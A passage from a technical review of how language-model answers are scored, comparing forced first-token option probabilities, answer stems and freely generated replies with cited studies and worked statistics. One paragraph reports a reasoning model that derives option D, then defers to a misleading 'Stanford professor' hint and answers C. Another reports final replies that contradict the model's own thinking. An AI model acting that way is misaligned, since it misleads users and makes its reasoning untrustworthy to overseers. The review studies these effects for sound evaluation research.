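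Falcon never put a letter first. Its option mass was low because its chat template, like Mistral's, leaves out the whitespace that should come before the reply, so the most probable next token was often just a space or a line break. For Phi-3, all five numbers began with the same token at the scored position, so their first tokens couldn't separate them however high the option mass was.

Fixing one of these faults can introduce another. G-Eval, a published prompt for rating summaries, ends without a space. Putting a space in front of each rating raised Qwen3-4B's option mass from 1.26 × 10⁻⁵ to 0.994. But all five ratings then began with the same space token, so a first-token scorer gave every summary the same score.

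Evaluators who read generated text can run into the same confusion. OpenCompass, an evaluation toolkit, includes 27 configurations in which a judge model sees a quoted question with lettered choices. The software takes the first "A" or "B" in the judge's reply as the verdict, with "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect. Guo and colleagues tested one of these configurations with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the judge, reordering the choices to change the right answer's letter. The judge returned the wrong verdict on 44 of 500 calls when the right answer's letter was also the letter for the wrong verdict, and on 1 of 500 when the right answer was "C" or "D".

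### Whether the forecasts improved

A higher option mass is only useful if the score then measures what the researcher wants. Guo and colleagues compared each forecast with whether the reader had in fact answered correctly, using the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. Pick one passage that the reader got right and one that it got wrong, both at random. The AUC is the probability that the first has the higher forecast, with ties counting as half:

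AUC = P(s₊ > s₋) + ½ P(s₊ = s₋)

A forecast unrelated to the outcome has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking has an AUC of 1. If two correct cases have forecasts of 0.8 and 0.4 and one incorrect case has a forecast of 0.6, one of the two pairs of a correct and an incorrect case is in the right order, so the AUC is 0.5. Only the order matters, so forecasts that are all far too high can still have a perfect AUC.

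On 240 passages, the AUC averaged over the three Qwen3 models was 0.4929 (95% interval 0.439 to 0.546) when the score was read at the start of the reply and 0.6152 when it was read after the answer stem. The paired gain was 0.122 (interval 0.045 to 0.199), although for Qwen3-14B alone the interval included zero. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's AUC rose from 0.5231 to 0.6044. The wording of the stem made little difference. In a second run, the Qwen3 models' AUC was 0.6145 with "Number:" and 0.6156 with the longer stem.

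These forecasts are still weak. For the Qwen3 models, their Brier score (mean squared error) after the stem was 0.2544, slightly worse than the 0.25 you would get by answering 50% every time.

Deleting the quoted instruction also brought the Qwen3 models' median option mass above 0.9998, but their average AUC reached only 0.565, so a high option mass doesn't guarantee a good score. Wiegreffe and colleagues saw something similar in older models, where showing the answer choices in the prompt greatly increased the probability on them but lowered accuracy for GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B.

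The AUC also doesn't measure whether the forced choice matches the model's own reply. At the start of the reply, the highest-scoring number for Qwen3-4B was 10 on 223 of the 240 passages, but when the model wrote freely, it forecast 50 on 167 of them. The forced choice and the free forecast therefore differ on at least 150 passages. For Qwen3-8B, the same calculation gives at least 217.

The written number was a poor predictor because the models wrote nearly the same number every time. Its AUC, averaged over the four models, was 0.536, against 0.613 for the score read after the stem. So the score that best predicts an outside fact is not necessarily the one that best describes what the model writes.

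### A score that worked in the tail

The second case Guo and colleagues studied shows why a low option mass suggests failure but doesn't prove it. It concerns lm-polygraph, a library that estimates how confident a model is in its own answers. The library's P(True) estimator gives the model a question and the model's answer, prompts it to say whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False, and reads the log-probability of the token "True" at the start of the reply. The library enables this estimator in 23 of its 30 evaluation configurations.

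The Qwen3 models were very unlikely to produce "True" or "False" as the next token. Together, the two tokens had a median probability of at most 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ on 500 questions from MMLU and 5.1 × 10⁻⁸ on 500 questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short written answers. On MMLU, an answer letter ranked first on 387, 496 and 500 questions for the three models. On TriviaQA, the models usually began with one of the labels, "(A" or "(B".

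The table shows how well three scores separated the models' right answers from their wrong ones, as AUCs averaged over the three models.

| Score | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of "True" | 0.503 | 0.473 |
| "True" against "False", same position | 0.660 | 0.860 |
| "A" against "B", after an answer stem | 0.632 | 0.868 |

Renormalising in place worked about as well as moving the scored position, even though the two tokens shared less than a millionth of the probability. The reason lies in how the library's score breaks down. Let M be the combined probability of "True" and "False", and R the share of it that goes to "True". Then

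log P("True") = log M + log R

R compares the two verdicts, while M mostly depends on how strongly the model favors writing something else next. For Qwen3-4B on MMLU, R alone had an AUC of 0.674. M alone had an AUC of 0.353, so right answers tended to come with a smaller M. Their product, which is the library's score, had an AUC of 0.423. Taking the ratio cancels M, which hides a low option mass but in this case also removed a misleading term.

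Renormalising doesn't always work. The forecasts in the reading task were also renormalised, but at the start of the reply they ranked no better than chance. The option mass was tiny in both cases, so only a comparison with the outcome could distinguish them.

### Failing to start an answer and choosing the wrong one

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, give a useful way to separate the two things that can go wrong at the scored position. Their prompts assign a word to a key, add hundreds of filler tokens and competing assignments, and ask for the original word. There are about 50 possible answers, each a single token. They compute two differences between logits:

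GateGap = (highest candidate logit) − (highest logit of any other token)

ValueGap = (correct candidate's logit) − (highest logit of any other candidate)

If GateGap is negative, the model under greedy decoding writes something that isn't a candidate, which the paper calls a gating error. If GateGap is positive and ValueGap is negative, the model starts an answer but picks the wrong one, a binding error.

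With 256 filler tokens between the assignments, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct wrote the correct word in 27.6% of trials, but the correct word ranked first among the candidates in 36.0%. Scoring only the candidates would therefore count some answers as correct that the model doesn't write. About 40% of this model's errors were gating errors, though binding errors were the majority in nearly every setting where the models performed poorly.

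The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Repeating the correct assignment every 128 tokens raised the base model Qwen2.5-3B from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400 at a distance of 1,024 tokens. On a harder version of the task at 2,048 tokens, where a Llama model had stopped starting answers, the same repetition barely helped (0% to 0.3%).

On a conflict item neither answer is correct, so the preference margin replaces ValueGap. The margin has no counterpart to GateGap, so a researcher has to report one separately. This should be the option mass if replies are sampled, or whether the most probable token is a candidate if decoding is greedy. Suppose two candidates have probabilities of 0.31 and 0.29 and "The" has 0.40. The option mass is 0.60, so most sampled replies begin with a candidate's first token, but greedy decoding always starts with "The". The two checks rarely conflict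 in practice. In 1,024 readings, Guo and colleagues found 13 where the most probable token was a candidate and the option mass was below half, or the reverse.

### Answer stems as a repair

In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) tested answer stems on eight instruction-tuned models and 14 multiple-choice benchmarks. Their default stem, "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:", goes inside the assistant's turn, so the model continues the stem as if it had written it. The table gives MMLU results for four of the models. A first token is valid if it is one of the option letters, and accuracy here is how often the correct letter scores highest among them.

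| Model | Valid first tokens | With the stem | Accuracy | With the stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2-7B | 85.9% | 97.0% | 68.9% | 69.1% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.7% | 41.2% | 76.4% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5% | 99.3% | 63.1% | 68.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 99.2% | 33.9% | 72.1% |

Gemma-2-9B began every reply with "The", and ranking the letters at that position was not much more accurate than guessing. Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-14B also rarely began with a letter, but their letter scores were nearly as accurate without the stem as with it. So how often a model fails to start with an option is a poor predictor of how much information its option scores have lost.

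Asking for the format in the prompt was less reliable than using the stem. Adding "Please answer only with" and the options to the prompt raised Gemma-2-9B to 70.2% on MMLU but lowered Mistral-Nemo-12B from 65.1% to 58.1%.

An answer stem also helps when a reply would begin with a valid option letter that isn't an answer, as in "A possible answer could be C". Option mass doesn't reveal this problem. Guo and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct's most probable first token was "A" on 49 of 64 forecasting prompts, as the article in openings such as "A clever question!" On a prompt that asked for a letter, that "A" would have counted towards the option mass.

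In an audit of Barua and colleagues' prompts, Gemma3, one of their models, generated "No" and gave very little probability to the candidate "no". They therefore started Gemma3's replies with the stem "The answer is" before scoring, which puts the candidate in mid-sentence, where lower case is natural. On 90 conflict items with Gemma3-4B, the stem raised the median combined probability of the two candidates' first differing tokens from 3.01 × 10⁻⁸ to 0.595.

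That increase is large, but it is only an increase in probability. It doesn't show how many margins changed sign, or how much was due to capitalisation and how much to position. The measure also differs slightly from the option mass, because when two candidates share their opening tokens, it is conditional on those tokens and can be high even if the model is unlikely to write them.

Barua and colleagues scored their other three models at the start of the reply, so comparing Gemma3 with those models varies both the model and the scored position. Even so, Gemma3's margins matched its generated choices about as often as the other models' margins matched theirs.

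### What an answer stem costs

An answer stem changes the context. The score after a stem s is log p(a | c, s), which describes a reply that the researcher started. The chain rule relates it to the model's own replies:

p(s, then a | c) = p(s | c) · p(a | c, s)

The first factor is the probability that the model would have begun with those words, which a researcher can compute by teacher forcing the stem. In the invented sky example, "The sky is" had a probability of 0.80, so the score after it described four-fifths of the model's replies. If a stem has a probability of one in a million, the score describes one reply in a million. The score may still match the model's usual choice, because many openings can lead to the same answer, but that is an assumption to check against generated replies. A high option mass after the stem doesn't test it.

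The available evidence on wording is fairly reassuring, with exceptions. Cappelletti and colleagues tried ten stems and found that, on most benchmarks, the average accuracy was close to that of their default stem. But on Moral Stories, a test of moral decisions, Gemma-7B had an accuracy of 77.5% without a stem, 64.3% with the default stem and 70.4% on average over the ten. Researchers who study preferences could miss a shift like this because they have no correct answers to check against.

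Barua and colleagues gave Gemma3 a different stem, "Based on my prior knowledge, the answer is", in the condition with neither image nor text. They subtracted that condition's margin from the others to estimate how much each source contributed, so for Gemma3 the difference also includes any effect of the change in wording.

A stem also makes some replies unlikely. A model shown an image and a passage that disagree might point out the contradiction or decline to choose, but it is unlikely to do either after "The answer is". The stem therefore raises the option mass partly by preventing replies that a user would have seen.

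Reading the score after the stem also removes any working that the model would have written before its answer. Cappelletti and colleagues compared the accuracy of these scores with that of open-ended replies, which a second model sorted into options. The two were similar on most benchmarks, but the scores were noticeably less accurate on MathQA, a set of mathematics problems, and on the harder ARC science questions. They attribute the gap to the reasoning that these questions require.

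## What changes when the model writes before it answers

Before it answers, a model may write a description of the image, a calculation or pages of reasoning. Asking for only the answer may not prevent this, because a model can reason without being told to. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) therefore uses one baseline that asks for the answer alone and another that starts the reply with an open answer box and lets the model generate at most 16 more tokens.

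### The sum over written text

The probability that a freely written reply gives answer a is the sum introduced earlier, where r is whatever the model writes first:

P(a | c) = Σᵣ p(r | c) · p(a | c, r)

A forced score at the start of the reply covers only the case where r, the text before the answer, is empty. If the model almost always writes something first, that case has almost no weight, so the forced score could take any value with almost no effect on P(a | c). Measuring the score more precisely wouldn't bring it closer to P(a | c).

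Suppose a chart shows sales of 40 and the accompanying report gives them as 60. Suppose also that the model always begins by either describing the chart or restating the report.

| Text before the answer | Probability of that text | "40" (image) | "60" (text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the chart | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Restates the report | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Nothing (forced score) | almost 0 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

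The forced comparison selects "60", with a margin of log(0.65/0.35) = 0.62 in favour of the text. But the model writes "40" in 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.69 of its replies. Changing the last row would change the forced choice but not how often the model writes "40".

*Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) treats the reasoning as a hidden variable in this way, and notes that there are far too many possible texts to sum over exactly. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) writes out the same sum and distinguishes it from the probability of an answer when the model doesn't think first.

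Researchers can still estimate the sum by sampling. The simplest method is to generate many replies and count the answers. Another is to sample N texts, stop each one just before its answer, score the candidates there and average the resulting probabilities:

P(a | c) ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ p(a | c, rᵢ)

A researcher can also compute forced scores after reasoning that the model wrote itself, then average them across samples. This is often more precise than counting the model's answers. In the chart example, the variance per sample is 0.69 × 0.31 = 0.214 for counted answers and 0.103 for averaged scores, so averaging needs about half as many samples for the same precision. The advantage disappears when the reasoning already settles the answer, because the score is then close to 0 or 1.

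The average has to be over probabilities, not margins. Suppose the text answer has a probability of 0.65 after 80% of the openings and 0.01 after the other 20%. The model then gives the text answer in 52.2% of replies, but the average margin favours the image answer (−0.42) because the few openings with extreme margins dominate it.

Correcting for length causes a similar problem. *Latent Chain-of-Thought for Visual Reasoning* (2025) samples several rationales for each question and picks the answer with the highest estimated likelihood, but it normalises that likelihood by the length of the rationale and answer, so the result no longer estimates how often the model gives each answer. Counting also has a weakness when answers are free text, because votes over exact strings can split between different wordings of the same answer, as *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) notes.

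### Scoring straight after a request to reason

Some evaluators add an instruction such as "Let me think step by step." to a multiple-choice question but score the option letters at the next token, before the model has written any reasoning. Li and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B on all 4,241 test questions in ScienceQA, some of which have images. They also let the model write its reasoning and extracted the answer afterwards.

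| Method | Accuracy | First option chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Letters scored, no reasoning cue | 80.76% | 52.30% |
| Letters scored right after the cue | 45.48% | 94.08% |
| Answer generated after the cue | 75.24% | 42.09% |

The accuracy figure for generated replies includes 215 that were marked wrong because no answer could be recovered from them. Among the replies with an answer, accuracy was about 79%, close to the score without the cue.

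The last two rows come from the same prompt, so the gap in accuracy means that the forced and generated answers differ on at least 29.8% of the questions. The true rate could be higher, since two wrong answers can also differ. The score without the cue is much closer to the accuracy of the generated answers, though similar accuracy doesn't guarantee the same choices.

To check whether the model was responding to the first option's content, Li and colleagues shuffled the options' contents five times while keeping the letters in order. After the cue, 93.54% of the forced choices still went to the first option. The forced choices scored 45.78%, while always picking "A" would have scored 40.0%. The test can't separate a preference for the letter "A" from a preference for the first position, because "A" was always the first option.

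The answer was still recoverable from the model's internal state. Li and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the correct option from the last layer's activations at the scored position. The probes reached 84.27% accuracy without the cue and 78.94% with it. Probe accuracy alone doesn't establish that the model uses the information, but the generated answers also recovered most of the lost accuracy. When the researchers retrained only the network's final projection onto the vocabulary, accuracy right after the cue rose to 70.90%, while accuracy without the cue barely changed.

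The cue also lowered the letters' combined probability about fourteenfold on questions with images, to 1.51 × 10⁻⁹. The combined probability of a set of common words for starting an explanation, such as "First" and "Let", rose from 3.7% to 14.9%. But the letters' combined probability must have been only about 2 × 10⁻⁸ before the cue, when the highest-scoring letter was usually right, so a low combined probability alone can't explain the collapse.

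Renormalising can't fix the score, because the 45.48% already comes from comparing the letters only with each other, and the cue changed the odds between them. On one question, the correct option "C" scored 0.904 without the cue, but "A" scored 0.980 with it. Across a sample of 200 questions, the correct letter lost much of its probability unless it came first. In the earlier P(True) case, by contrast, the ratio between the two verdicts was still informative.

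The size of the effect depended on how strongly the wording encouraged a long explanation. Accuracy was between 45% and 53% after each of four step-by-step requests, and 77.18% after the single word "Reasoning:". The effect also depended on which strings were scored. When these were full answer texts, with scores averaged over length, accuracy was 52.32% without the cue and 55.41% with it.

Results varied across other benchmarks and models. On AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 82.48% to 28.47%. LLaVA-1.5-7B lost only 3 points on the ScienceQA questions with images. On MMBench, a general test of vision-language models, the cue raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 93.31% to 99.11%. Li and colleagues give no first-option rate for MMBench, so it's unclear whether the cue improved the model's decisions or made it default to an option that happened to be correct often.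 The direction of the error on a new dataset is therefore hard to predict.

### Whether the answer is settled before the writing

A forced score at the start could still predict the model's answer if that answer is effectively settled before the model writes. Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) tested this on 18 models in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*. They had each model reason in steps, cut the reasoning off after each step, added "Answer:" and read the probabilities of the option letters. This gives p(a | c, r) for progressively longer opening portions of the same reply.

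They conclude that models tend to commit early and then reinforce their first answer. In replies that ended with the right answer, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct's top option stopped changing at a median of step 0, before any reasoning. For the Thinking version, trained to reason at length, the median was step 6.

The counts of right and wrong answers before and after reasoning show how much remains unresolved. They cover 436 mathematics problems with diagrams. The text-dominant version states the whole problem in words alongside the diagram, while the vision-only version puts everything in the image.

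| Model and version | Stayed right | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Stayed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, text-dominant | 242 | 30 | 96 | 68 |
| Instruct, vision-only | 106 | 47 | 146 | 137 |
| Thinking, text-dominant | 122 | 5 | 185 | 124 |
| Thinking, vision-only | 92 | 16 | 162 | 166 |

On the text-dominant problems, the Instruct model's answer changed from right to wrong or the reverse on 126 items (29%), and the Thinking model's did on 190 (44%). The true rates of change may be higher, because an answer that stayed wrong may have moved from one wrong option to another. So although the models tend to commit early, a teacher-forced score taken before the reasoning would have failed to predict the final answer on a large share of items.

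The Thinking model's early scores were little better than guessing. They were right on 127 of the 436 text-dominant items (29%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. After reasoning, the model's accuracy was 70%. Part of the difference may come from the scored position, since the model's training does little to prepare it to answer straight after the prompt. The counts don't separate that from the effect of the reasoning itself.

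Forecasting is a more favourable case. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) made a model trained to predict news events answer before reasoning. They found that its forecasts were largely fixed by then, and that reasoning gave a real but small gain in accuracy. When they used the spread of the early answers to each question to decide whether it needed full reasoning, they cut the number of generated tokens by 30% to 47% with no loss of accuracy.

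The forecasting prompts included retrieved news articles, and the model did best when one of them contained the answer. A geometry problem usually requires a calculation, so writing before answering can change the answer more. The saving also came from treating questions differently according to how settled their early answers were, so it doesn't show that a single forced score is safe on every question.

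### When the written text contradicts the image

On a conflict item, the model's own writing can become further evidence. Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, measured the effect of a single sentence by placing it at the start of a model's thinking, the working that a reasoning model writes before its final reply, and letting the model continue. For a photograph of a tennis player in black shorts, the false sentence described the shorts as blue. The control was a neutral sentence about examining the image carefully.

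They tested ten open reasoning models on 1,000 photographs, 1,000 charts and 1,000 mathematics problems shown as images. For each model, they kept only the items it answered correctly both with no inserted sentence and with a true sentence inserted. In a further test, they replaced the image with text containing the same evidence and kept the items the model could solve in both forms. The table gives averages over the ten models.

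| Items | Right after neutral sentence | Right after false sentence | Gave the false answer | Right after false sentence, evidence as text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 94.3% | 49.8% | 46.0% | 85.7% |
| Charts | 96.0% | 69.1% | 19.8% | 78.7% |
| Mathematics | 93.6% | 77.6% | 14.3% | 86.9% |

The image and question stayed the same, so the drop from the second column to the third shows how strongly p(a | c, r) depends on r. Even on photographs where a model had given the right answer a probability of at least 0.99 without an inserted sentence, it recovered from the false sentence only 47.5% of the time. A probability near 1 after one piece of reasoning therefore doesn't imply a high probability after another.

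These figures don't show how often the models would write such a sentence themselves, because Lyu and colleagues fixed the text in advance. The sum multiplies the effect of each text by the probability that the model writes it. If a model misdescribes a clear photograph once in a hundred replies, even a complete reversal after that mistake changes its overall answer rate by at most one percentage point. Models could misdescribe blurred images or crowded charts often enough to change the rate substantially.

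Models differed in whether they answered more accurately with the false sentence in the user's prompt or in their own thinking. On a subset of the photographs, Kimi-VL-A3B gave the right answer 16.9% of the time with the sentence in its thinking and 63.5% with it in the prompt. Gemma-4-26B was right 83.6% of the time with it in its thinking and 37.4% with it in the prompt. Testing whether a model follows a text supplied by the user therefore doesn't show what it would do after writing the same claim itself.

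Sánchez Villegas and colleagues tested the influence of the prompt by adding a misleading hint to problems that were otherwise entirely in the image. One such hint was that a Stanford professor had given a particular answer. Most kinds of hint made the hinted answer more common, although the models usually solved these problems without a hint. In one reply, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking worked out option D and confirmed it by a second method, but then wrote that it should follow the professor and answered C, so only the end of the reply shows which source it followed.

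A model's final answer may differ from the one it reached in its thinking. Lyu and colleagues found 2,914 cases in which the model reached the false answer in its thinking, and in 742 of them, or 25%, the final reply gave the right answer. For MiMo-VL-7B, this happened in 290 of 651 cases. A researcher who scores the candidates inside the thinking, or extracts an answer from it, would misidentify the final answer in all of these cases. To match what a user sees, the researcher has to score the candidates at the point where the final reply gives its answer.

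They also tested whether the margin between the right and false answers, measured before the model continued, could predict whether it would recover or err. They measured the margin with the logit lens, which converts an intermediate layer's activations into next-token probabilities. At the last token of the inserted sentence, the margin failed to separate later recoveries from later errors in 19 of 20 combinations of model and layer. Averaged over the next 32 tokens, it did separate them at every layer tested in InternVL3.5-8B, but only at the last few in MiMo-VL-7B. In these two models, the information that distinguished the outcomes mostly appeared as the model wrote. However, neither answer is likely to come right after the inserted sentence, so the margin there may be a poor measure.

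### Predicting events in the world

A forced score can be more accurate about the world than an answer reached after reasoning. Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua (2026), in *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models*, asked models to predict what real customers would do. The four tasks covered grocery coupons in Southeast Asia, online shopping vouchers, customers' reactions when a shop dropped a product, and grocery campaigns in the United States. The models saw a customer's history and an offer, and the researchers compared three ways of getting a prediction:

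- For the scored readout, the prompt asks for exactly YES or NO, and the researchers read the share of YES at the first token.
- For the generated readout, the model first writes two to four sentences of reasoning. The researchers then add the same YES or NO request and read the share of YES again.
- For the stated probability, the model gives a number from 0 to 100 before any verdict.

The generated readout is also a forced score, despite its name. It measures p(YES | c, r) after the model has written one piece of reasoning r, so it is a one-sample estimate of the sum.

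The scored readout ranked customers better in 12 of 13 comparisons, usually by 1.5 to 14.5 points of AUC. One of the 12 used GPT-5.5, whose interface doesn't provide token probabilities, so it compared a number the model gave before reasoning with one it gave after. Kraisingkorn and colleagues report a sign-test p-value of about 0.003, but the test treats the comparisons as independent, and many of them share a model or a set of customers. The consistent direction is still fairly convincing, especially because the confidence intervals on the US grocery data all exclude zero.

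The exception was a model with no training on customer behaviour, which did 2.2 points better on the coupon task after reasoning. The gap was large, at 9.3 to 13.7 points across three tasks, for a version trained to write a rationale before each decision. On the coupon task, that version's scored predictions had a rank correlation of 0.716 with the customer's past redemption rate, the most useful fact in the prompt. After reasoning, the correlation fell to 0.305, and only 17% of the rationales mentioned the rate. Empty or neutral thinking blocks made almost no difference on the voucher task, so the content of the reasoning mattered more than its format.

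Sampling noise explains part of the gap, since each prediction used a single rationale. Averaging over three rationales closed 28% of the gap. More samples would probably close somewhat more, but they can't restore information that the rationales consistently leave out.

Good ranking did not always come with good calibration. The table gives results on the 2,000 coupon cases for one model trained on several customer tasks. The customers used 19.9% of the coupons.

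| Readout | AUC | Brier score | Average probability of YES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored | 0.697 | 0.469 | 0.759 |
| Generated | 0.682 | 0.219 | 0.213 |
| Stated probability | 0.689 | 0.149 | 0.222 |

A constant forecast of 19.9% would have a Brier score of 0.159, so only the stated probability did better, and only slightly. The best method also depended on the model. For a version trained on the US grocery task, scoring the options gave a Brier score of 0.104, against 0.120 for a constant forecast, and asking it to state a probability lowered its AUC by 4.6 points without improving calibration.

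All these results measure accuracy about customers, which, as in the earlier forecasting task, is separate from matching what the model writes. The last column of the table suggests that the scored readout would be a poor match for the written answers of a model that reasons first. If the model drew its verdicts from these probabilities, it would answer YES for about 76% of the customers without reasoning and about 21% after reasoning. A company could reasonably use the scored readout to rank customers, but a researcher who used it to report how often the model tells users YES would be badly wrong if the model normally writes its reasoning first.

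### Refusals and hedged replies

A forced comparison always returns one of the candidates. A model that writes freely can also refuse, point out that the image and text disagree, give both answers, or say that it can't tell. None of these is a decidable answer, meaning one that matches exactly one candidate.

Some of these replies are easier to detect from probabilities than others. If the model usually refuses in its first words, the option mass at the start of the reply will be low. But a reply such as "Blue, although the passage describes the sky as gray" begins with a candidate, so it counts fully as "blue" in the forced score. If the model reasons first and then declines to choose, a low option mass at the start shows only that the model would begin with something other than an option.

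Adding a refusal to the list of candidates only partly solves the problem. There are many ways to refuse, and the first token alone can't identify them, because "I" can begin both "I can't tell" and "I can see a blue sky". Adding "unclear" as an option in the prompt may make that reply more common, because it presents it as acceptable.

The effect of leaving out refusals depends on the questions. *HealMed* (2026) counted explicit refusals by four commercial models on open-ended medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o had the highest overall rate, 0.44%, and Gemini-3-Flash never refused. Leaving out refusals would hardly change the results on questions like these.

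Refusal rates can be much higher when the subject is sensitive and the prompt allows the model to decline. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) asked older models to rate how offensive texts were. When prompts didn't insist on an answer, Llama3-8B refused 54.64% of the time and Gemma2-9B 39.65%. Stricter prompts generally produced fewer refusals. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that two models almost never refused multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, including questions they mostly refused in open-ended form.

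There is less evidence on refusals and hedges when images and texts conflict. *Uncertainty, Not Concealment* (2026) gave vision-language models matched and mismatched pairs of images and texts and sorted their verdicts into "supports", "contradicts", "inconclusive" and invalid replies. No model answered "contradicts". InternVL2-8B's replies were inconclusive 14.8% of the time in one condition and at most 2.7% of the time in two others, while Qwen2-VL's were inconclusive less than 1% of the time. Depending on the condition, 60.7% to 78.6% of LLaVA-7B's replies didn't follow the required format, while Qwen2-VL's always did. A forced comparison between "supports" and "contradicts" would have returned a verdict in place of each inconclusive or invalid reply.

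## How often the two measures agree on ordinary questions

Researchers can test how well a forced score predicts a written answer by taking both measurements on the same items and counting the matches. Some matches may be due to chance, and some mismatches may occur because a model that samples its replies can answer the same question differently each time. On questions without conflicting sources, published agreement rates run from under 50% to almost 97%. Much of that spread seems to come from how tightly the prompt controls the reply and where in the reply the researchers read the score.

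### Raw agreement and kappa

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 items, each with a text answer and an image answer, and every generated reply is decidable. The counts below are invented.

| | Generated: text | Generated: image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced: text | 515 | 185 | 700 |
| Forced: image | 65 | 235 | 300 |
| Total | 580 | 420 | 1,000 |

The raw agreement is the share of items on which both measures give the same answer, here (515 + 235)/1,000 = 75%.

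Some of those matches would occur even if the two measures had nothing to do with each other. The forced measure picks the text answer on 70% of items and the generated one on 58%. If they were independent, both would pick text on 0.70 × 0.58 = 40.6% of items and image on 0.30 × 0.42 = 12.6%, so they would agree on 53.2% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement p_o gets from the chance level p_e towards perfect agreement:

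κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.750 − 0.532) / (1 − 0.532) = 0.47

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, so 75% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. Kappa can't reach 1 here because the two measures pick the text answer at different rates. They could agree on at most 58% + 30% = 88% of items, which would give a kappa of 0.74.

Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when nearly all items get the same answer. If both measures choose text 95% of the time and agree on 92% of items, chance agreement is 90.5% and kappa is only 0.16. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which compares two annotators' ratings of legal summaries, reports this problem and describes kappa as unstable and uninformative on its own in such cases. Reporting the full two-by-two table avoids the problem because readers can compute both raw agreement and kappa from it.

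Undecidable replies can change the result more than the choice of statistic does. If the researcher had started with 1,250 items and dropped 250 because the model refused or hedged, the two measures would still agree on 75% of the remaining items but only 60% of the original ones.

### Agreement and the size of the margin

Not every disagreement is equally informative. Take a model that always answers with one of two single-token candidates, and sample one reply per item at temperature 1. The probability that the reply matches the sign of the preference margin m is

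P(match) = 1 / (1 + e^(−|m|))

| Size of margin | Expected match, sampled reply | Expected match, greedy reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 100% |
| 1 | 73% | 100% |
| 2 | 88% | 100% |
| 4 | 98% | 100% |

A researcher can group the items by margin and compare the observed agreement in each group with this curve. If 400 of the 1,000 items have margins below 0.5, sampling alone would produce between 151 and 200 disagreements among them, so 180 would be unsurprising. Disagreement on a quarter of the items with margins above 4 would need another explanation, such as low option mass or reasoning that changes the answer.

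The curve applies to summed scores, because averaging over tokens shrinks the margins of long answers. It also explains why an overall agreement percentage doesn't transfer well between datasets. The same model and method will show higher agreement on easy questions with large margins than on questions with small margins.

### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect forced score can't predict a randomly sampled answer every time. The highest agreement it could reach is the noise ceiling, which a researcher can estimate by sampling each item twice and checking how often the two answers match.

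If the model gives the text answer with probability p, two independent replies match with probability s = p² + (1 − p)². For p = 0.7, this is 0.58. A forced choice does better than a second sample, because it picks the likelier answer every time and so matches a single reply with probability 0.7. For one item with two possible answers, the ceiling follows from the self-agreement:

max(p, 1 − p) = (1 + √(2s − 1)) / 2

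Over a whole dataset, the ceiling lies between the average self-agreement and the value this formula gives for that average. If the model in the invented table agreed with itself on 80% of items, the ceiling would be between 80% and 89%. The observed 75% would then be 5 to 14 points below it, and only that gap would count against the forced score. Comparing the forced choice with the most common of many sampled replies removes most of this noise, as does greedy decoding.

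Truncating the distribution before sampling could also make the two measures disagree, but one measurement suggests that the effect is small. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) scores every number a model could choose from a range instead of sampling repeatedly. It measures how uneven the choices are by total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1. With a range of 30 and temperature 1, a common truncation rule (top-p 0.95) added a median of 0.035 to that distance. The probability of writing a bare number at all varied far more, from 0.211 to nearly 1 across the instruction-tuned conditions that the study kept for its main analysis.

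Answer extraction also adds some error. For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), an author checked 1,280 replies by hand and disagreed with the automatic extraction or grading on 17, or 1.3%. The rate was 4% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The software had marked most of the checked replies wrong or unreadable, so errors were probably rarer among the replies that weren't checked. Errors this rare can't explain a 25% disagreement rate, but they matter when agreement is close to 100%.

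### The first-token studies of 2024

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared first-token scores with written answers item by item. They tested six chat models, all long superseded: three sizes of Llama 2, two versions of Mistral 7B, and Mixtral 8x7B. They used questions from MMLU and 414 opinion-poll questions about public issues from OpinionQA. They asked each model every question ten times, with the options in different orders, and decoded greedily.

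For the forced choice, they took the option letter with the highest probability at the first token. For the written choice, they trained a classifier on hand-labelled replies. The classifier was 99% accurate on the opinion questions, compared with 55% for simple string matching. The table shows the results on MMLU when the prompt asked for a single letter.

| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
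|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
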